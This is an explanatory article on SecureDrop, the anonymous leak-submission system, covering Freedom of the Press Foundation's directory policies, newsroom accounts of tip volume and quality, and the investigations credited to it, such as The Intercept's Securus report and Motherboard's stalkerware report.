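FPF can remove an instance from the directory at its discretion. The manual gives three examples of grounds for doing so:

- the instance is stuck on an old version of the software and is no longer secure
- nobody has been able to reach it for a long time
- its setup, or its landing page, departs from FPF's recommendations so far that it may put sources at risk

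An instance that leaves the directory also loses its onion name. Except in an emergency, FPF tries to give the newsroom a "substantial grace period" before withdrawing the name, so the newsroom can tell its sources which address to use. The long address does not depend on FPF and keeps working as long as the newsroom runs the server.

FPF does not specify how long an instance can be unreachable before it removes the entry, so a dead address may stay in the directory for some time. A dead address does not necessarily mean that the newsroom has changed it, and a source should check any replacement found elsewhere before trusting it.

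A newsroom that shuts down its instance can avoid some of this confusion. FPF asks for notice so it can update the onion name on the same day, and it tries to answer any request for a change within two business days. According to SecureDrop's instructions for taking an instance down, the administrator should also talk to the journalists first, so they can warn active sources and pause the conversations or move them elsewhere. Sources have to log in to read replies, so a source who does not come back in time may find that the server is gone.

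FPF calls the directory incomplete. A newsroom may be missing because it hasn't applied, didn't meet the rules on landing pages, or asked to be removed. FPF warns newsrooms that a listing can attract spam, and offers to remove an instance from the directory if spam increases. A small team that checks the inbox by hand may value less spam more than extra visibility.

An outsider usually cannot tell which of these reasons applies, so a missing entry is not evidence that an instance is fake or unsafe. But without an entry to compare with the landing page, a source has to rely on the newsroom's website alone, unless the newsroom has published the address somewhere else, such as in its printed edition.

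## How much SecureDrop is used and what it has contributed to reporting

Nobody knows how many documents and messages have passed through SecureDrop, or how many stories have come of them. FPF can't see into the instances, and the servers keep little that would help a newsroom count its own submissions. According to SecureDrop's documentation, the software does not record a source's internet address, browser or operating system, and it keeps the date and time of only the newest message from each source. FPF also encourages journalists to clear the server regularly and keep whatever they need offline, so a newsroom can't count last year's submissions unless someone kept a separate tally.

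Stories that began in SecureDrop are even harder to count, because most newsrooms will not identify them. John Cook, then executive editor of Gawker Media, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to SecureDrop* (2016), the Tow Center's study of early users, that he would have liked to boast about such stories. But he feared that an employer might then look for Tor on someone's work laptop. The Globe and Mail decided before launching SecureDrop never to say that a story had come through it. A HuffPost journalist gave a reason unrelated to protecting sources, telling Di Salvo (2021), in *Securing Whistleblowing in the Digital Age*, that most readers wouldn't know what SecureDrop was.

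It is also unclear what should count as a SecureDrop story. Steven Rich, a database editor at The Washington Post, said that sources rarely leak an entire story and that what they send is "the tip of the iceberg". The journalists who check the inbox usually pass a tip to a colleague and may never learn what became of it. Some journalists move the source to Signal or encrypted email after the first exchange, so most of the reporting may happen outside SecureDrop.

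### The Tow Center's interviews

Charles Berret, then a doctoral candidate at Columbia University, researched SecureDrop for the Tow Center in early 2016. He interviewed twelve journalists and three technical administrators at ten organizations with SecureDrop, plus five people who developed the system or trained journalists to use it. Every organization except ProPublica told him that it regularly received useful tips or published stories based on submissions.

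"Nine out of ten" is weaker evidence than it sounds. Because of the "or", a newsroom could be among the nine without having published anything. Most interviewees would not identify a single story, so Berret had to take their word. He spoke only to current users, which left out any newsroom that had tried SecureDrop and given up. FPF had guided many of the installations and introduced him to many of the journalists. Judging by the people he thanks, the ten included a watchdog group (the Project On Government Oversight) and two reporters with their own instances (Barton Gellman and Kevin Poulsen). The sample covered a good share of the people using SecureDrop at the time, but we can't learn much from it about the newsrooms that joined later.

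At The Intercept, Micah Lee at first checked the SecureDrop inbox alone, and a group later joined him to review submissions. Betsy Reed, the editor, said good stories were arriving more often as people learned about the system, though the vast majority of leads came to nothing. Lee said that in a typical case, the staff would find a submission fairly interesting, discuss it for a while and drop it.

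The Washington Post had three journalists who assessed tips and distributed them around the newsroom. They wrote back to tell the source that a reporter was looking into the tip, and interesting tips got a week or two of preliminary reporting. Julie Tate, one of the three, said the paper had "definitely" had success with SecureDrop but would not describe the stories. At The Globe and Mail, a handful of investigative reporters checked the system about three times a week. Alasdair McKie, the editor who looked after it, said the first story came almost immediately after the launch.

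Gawker advertised its instance in a daily post across its blogs. Three trained people checked the instance and emailed a report to a small group each day. Cook said that a SecureDrop tip had led to a long investigation, still in progress, which he would not discuss.

Of the five newsrooms, only ProPublica estimated how often new sources used SecureDrop. Mike Tigas, who maintained its instance, logged in about once a week and spent about an hour on it. He estimated that a new source with a potential story turned up about once a week, but said these were rarely useful leads. A few had sent useful tips, but none of those sources had become a regular contact. ProPublica had also used the system for a source who was already in touch with a reporter by encrypted email. The source had a cache of documents too large to send that way, so the reporter suggested SecureDrop.

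Gellman kept the best numbers. His personal instance received more than 500 messages from about 100 usernames between July 2014 and January 2016, although one person can register several usernames. Fewer than a tenth of his contacts provided useful information, and three provided something "significant and journalistically valuable". Gellman was famous for his work on the Snowden documents, so a less well-known reporter could expect a different mix of messages.

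In March 2016 Berret also searched a public directory at MIT for PGP keys, which people use to receive encrypted email, registered to newsroom addresses. The New York Times and the BBC had the most, and neither had SecureDrop yet. The BBC's 94 keys equaled half of one percent of its staff, while ProPublica's 13 equaled nearly a quarter. At The Globe and Mail, most of the keys date from the months after SecureDrop's launch, but at The Washington Post the launch made little visible difference. The data are rough, because anyone can register a key to someone else's address and some of the keys belonged to IT staff. At best they suggest that installing SecureDrop sometimes goes along with wider security training, and they don't measure how often sources used SecureDrop.

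### What arrives, and how newsrooms check it

Journalists were much more willing to discuss the junk they receive. Some of it comes from well-meaning hackers who test the system for flaws or confirm that it is online. Gellman received at least four submissions containing malware, one of them disguised as a list of stolen credit card numbers. About twenty of the messages he received contained "elaborate and implausible theories". Gawker's first few days were the worst anyone described, with pornography, pictures of dead bodies and huge videos that people uploaded to clog the system. When The New Yorker opened Strongbox, more than half of the submissions were fiction or poetry.

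Other submissions are sincere but of little use. ProPublica heard from people who wanted to be sources but had nothing newsworthy. Tate sometimes received pages from a published book, with an explanation of what the sender thought they revealed. McKie saw some value in such tips because they can draw a reporter's attention to something readers care about.

The newsrooms disagreed about whether SecureDrop attracts more cranks than other channels. Cook thought such a laborious system appealed to people who were "paranoid and distrustful". McKie found that most submissions were in good faith and thought the extra effort put off people who were only playing around. HuffPost told Di Salvo much the same, having found that a public address for encrypted email drew too much spam. Gawker had unusually dedicated trolls, which may explain some of the difference.

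In most of the newsrooms that Berret studied, no more than four people checked the inbox, typically three times a week. They passed anything promising to the reporter who covered the subject, who then followed it up through ordinary reporting. Cook said there was nothing special about verifying a SecureDrop tip.

But reporters may not know who a source is, so they can't weigh the person's job, motives or record as they usually would. Poulsen said he still preferred to know, but thought surveillance had made it necessary to accept material from strangers more readily. Gellman spent some time exposing a "sophisticated fabricator" who sent forged documents under a well-prepared false identity. Some sources also never return to answer a reporter's questions.

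*Crypto-Book* (2014) proposed Crypto-Drop, an addition to SecureDrop that would let a source sign a document as an anonymous member of a group, such as a company's employees. The journalist could confirm that someone in the group had signed it, without learning who. This would help expose an outsider posing as an employee. The signature would not show that the document was true, and if the group were small, it could narrow the search for the source.

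### Newsroom accounts since 2016

Di Salvo examined the web pages of 22 English-language outlets and interviewed six journalists in the first half of 2020. Five spoke about their newsrooms and one in a personal capacity. He approached at least one journalist at every outlet, but many did not reply, and the Financial Times declined to discuss its security. He also looked for people with an evident interest in the subject, so his interviewees probably thought better of SecureDrop than their colleagues did. Even so, their experiences varied widely:

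| Outlet | What its journalist reported in 2020 |
|---|---|
| The Guardian | Useful information every week, though on some days nothing of interest |
| CBC | Tips ranging from small-city government stories to sensitive documents and newsworthy videos |
| HuffPost | A "decent amount", some of it viable; most sources could manage with ordinary email |
| USA Today | Quite a lot of messages, but no published story that the interviewee knew of |
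| Vice (Motherboard) | One or two submissions a day at most, and perhaps one useful submission a year |

The number of submissions doesn't explain why the Guardian got much more useful material through SecureDrop than Vice did. Vice could have received several hundred submissions a year and still found only one that it could use. The USA Today journalist suggested that the subjects an outlet covers matter, since the paper had few reporters covering the intelligence agencies. The Guardian was also known for the Snowden stories, which may have brought it better sources.

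These accounts can't show whether use has grown, because no newsroom gave comparable figures in both years. Of the five newsrooms, only the Guardian also took part in the Tow Center study, and Berret's contact at the paper was a technical administrator.

In its review of 2025, Freedom of the Press Foundation called SecureDrop "more important than ever". It argued that US agencies had closed off public records and fired inspectors general, so journalists had to depend on insiders who were increasingly afraid to talk. That is a plausible reason to expect more submissions, and it fits the renewed interest from newsrooms after the 2024 election. But the review gives no figures for submissions or published stories, so it does not show that frightened employees are using the system.

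### Stories that outlets have attributed to SecureDrop

News outlets have clearly credited SecureDrop for at least two major investigations. The earlier is The Intercept's *Not So Securus* (2015), which credits SecureDrop in its first paragraph. An anonymous hacker had sent records from Securus, a Dallas company that provides phone services to prisons and jails. The 37-gigabyte file contained data spread across hundreds of tables. After merging them and removing duplicates, The Intercept had records of more than 70 million calls, with links to the recordings. Over 63,000 prisoners had made the calls between December 2011 and spring 2014.

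The reporters looked up nearly 1.3 million phone numbers in a public business directory. They found that Securus had recorded more than 14,000 calls to lawyers' numbers, though conversations between lawyers and clients are normally confidential. The true figure was probably higher, since the search missed lawyers' cellphones. More than 12,000 of the calls were to lawyers in Missouri, where Securus had promised in a 2011 bid not to record privileged calls.

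The source dropped out of contact soon after delivering the files, but the reporters could check them in other ways. They sent one lawyer a list of the calls to her office, and she confirmed at least one from her own case files. DataBreaches.net quotes their account in *Not So Securus Part 2* (2016).

The story's effects are harder to establish. *Securus Settles Lawsuit Alleging Improper Recording of Privileged Inmate Calls* (The Intercept, 2016) reports a settlement in Austin, Texas, four months after the leak became public, but lawyers and a prisoners' group had filed that suit in April 2014, before the story ran. A class action in California is more likely to be connected to the leak. *Securus Faces Lawsuit Over Recorded Attorney Calls* (Friedmann, 2016) dates it to May 2016, six months after the story. In May 2020, Law360 reported that Securus had agreed to revise its privacy protocols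 and submit compliance reports twice a year to end a class action by former prisoners and defense lawyers. The timing suggests that the leak may have contributed, but doesn't prove it.

The second case is *Inside The Stalkerware Surveillance Market*, an April 2017 investigation by Motherboard, Vice's technology site. Two hackers had broken into Retina-X and FlexiSpy, companies that sold software for secretly monitoring phones. They gave Motherboard data on about 130,000 account holders, "in part via the leaking platform SecureDrop". The article does not say which files came that way. The person from Vice whom Di Salvo interviewed said the newsroom had asked the source for permission to mention SecureDrop.

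The material included customer accounts, internal company files, and photos and text messages taken from people's phones. Motherboard reported that many customers were ordinary people spying on their partners; in one case, a police officer's wife was reading his messages. To check the data, reporters matched names and email addresses to public profiles, tested whether some addresses already had accounts, and contacted customers, some of whom confirmed their purchases. The Retina-X hacker told Motherboard that the public needed to know about the spying but that the stolen files should stay private. By going to reporters, the hacker could expose the companies without posting victims' photos online.

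A week later, customers said neither company had told them about the breach, according to a Motherboard report quoted by Dissent (2017) in *A Week Later, Hacked Spyware Vendors Haven't Warned Their 130,000 Customers*. The hackers had also wiped company servers, so the reporting did not cause all of the disruption to the two businesses. US regulators later made Retina-X change its apps to display an icon on any phone being monitored, PortSwigger reported, but nothing shows that the leak led to that order.

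SecureDrop has certainly contributed to more stories than these. By spring 2016 The Intercept had acknowledged three, and Lee said that others had come through SecureDrop that it had not acknowledged. Berret places the second of the three two weeks after the Securus report, but the article he cites appeared six days after it and is about how well mass surveillance has stopped terrorist attacks. The reference may be a mistake, so that story can't safely be added to the list. MormonLeaks (2017), a site that publishes documents about the Mormon church, announced that it took submissions through SecureDrop but did not connect the system to a particular document. The Snowden files don't belong on the list because Snowden reached Gellman by encrypted email.

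The sources in both confirmed cases were hackers, not employees. This is probably one reason the outlets felt able to name SecureDrop, because a company can't identify an outside hacker by checking its staff's laptops for Tor. Lee said The Intercept had looked for ways the disclosure might harm its source and found none. A similar disclosure could easily harm a civil servant with access to a secret file. The public list is therefore likely to leave out insiders, the people SecureDrop was mainly meant to protect.

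### Is it too hard for sources?

A low number of good tips could also mean that some people with good material never manage to send it. Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Snitches Get Stitches* after checking each step of using SecureDrop for places where a newcomer might struggle. They expected novices to have trouble installing Tor Browser, opening onion links and storing the codename securely. They did not test this on novices, so the paper does not measure how many people give up.

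Journalists have mixed impressions of how easy SecureDrop is for sources to use. A Nieman Lab writer tried it in early 2017 and found it easy, needing only "one quick download and a codename". Vice's interviewee thought it was a little complicated for some leakers. The USA Today journalist was less worried, expecting people who really needed it to make the effort. But a newsroom receives SecureDrop submissions only from people who managed to use it, so it cannot tell from its inbox how many others gave up at the onion address, or used ordinary email instead and got caught.

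Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues' more serious objection was that anonymity depends on how many people could have been the source, which better design would not change. In case studies from Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity, that number was usually small, and sometimes only one person had known the information. Hiding the sender's internet address would do little to protect that person. Using Tor can also single a source out, and FPF's advice to stay off workplace networks helps only if the source reads it in time. The Cambridge researchers accept that such tools can greatly reduce the risk when there are many possible suspects and the opponent is technically skilled. Those conditions fit a leak from a large intelligence agency much better than one from a small hospital department.

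### The case for keeping it anyway

Supporters of SecureDrop don't usually claim that it produces many stories. The Globe and Mail added up the equipment and staff time and decided that a single story would justify the expense. Cook said the same of one story a year. The Vice journalist, who had hoped for more, compared SecureDrop to a wheelchair ramp at a restaurant, which should be there even if no one needs it on most days. At ProPublica's rate of an hour a week, checking the inbox would take about fifty hours a year, which is little time for an investigation on the scale of the Securus story but a lot for a small newsroom that receives nothing.

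Poulsen set a lower standard for SecureDrop's success. He said he designed it to let people communicate with him more safely, not to attract stories that a newsroom would otherwise miss. By that standard, it works whenever someone uses it instead of email, even if the tip is no good.

The argument that SecureDrop's best results are secret is harder to assess. It is certainly true in part, since The Globe and Mail says it has published such stories but refuses to identify them. But a newsroom that won't discuss its results could have many hidden successes or none. Secrecy also can't explain every newsroom's short list of known stories. Journalists at USA Today and Vice could have declined to comment on their results, but they said SecureDrop had brought them little or nothing they could publish.
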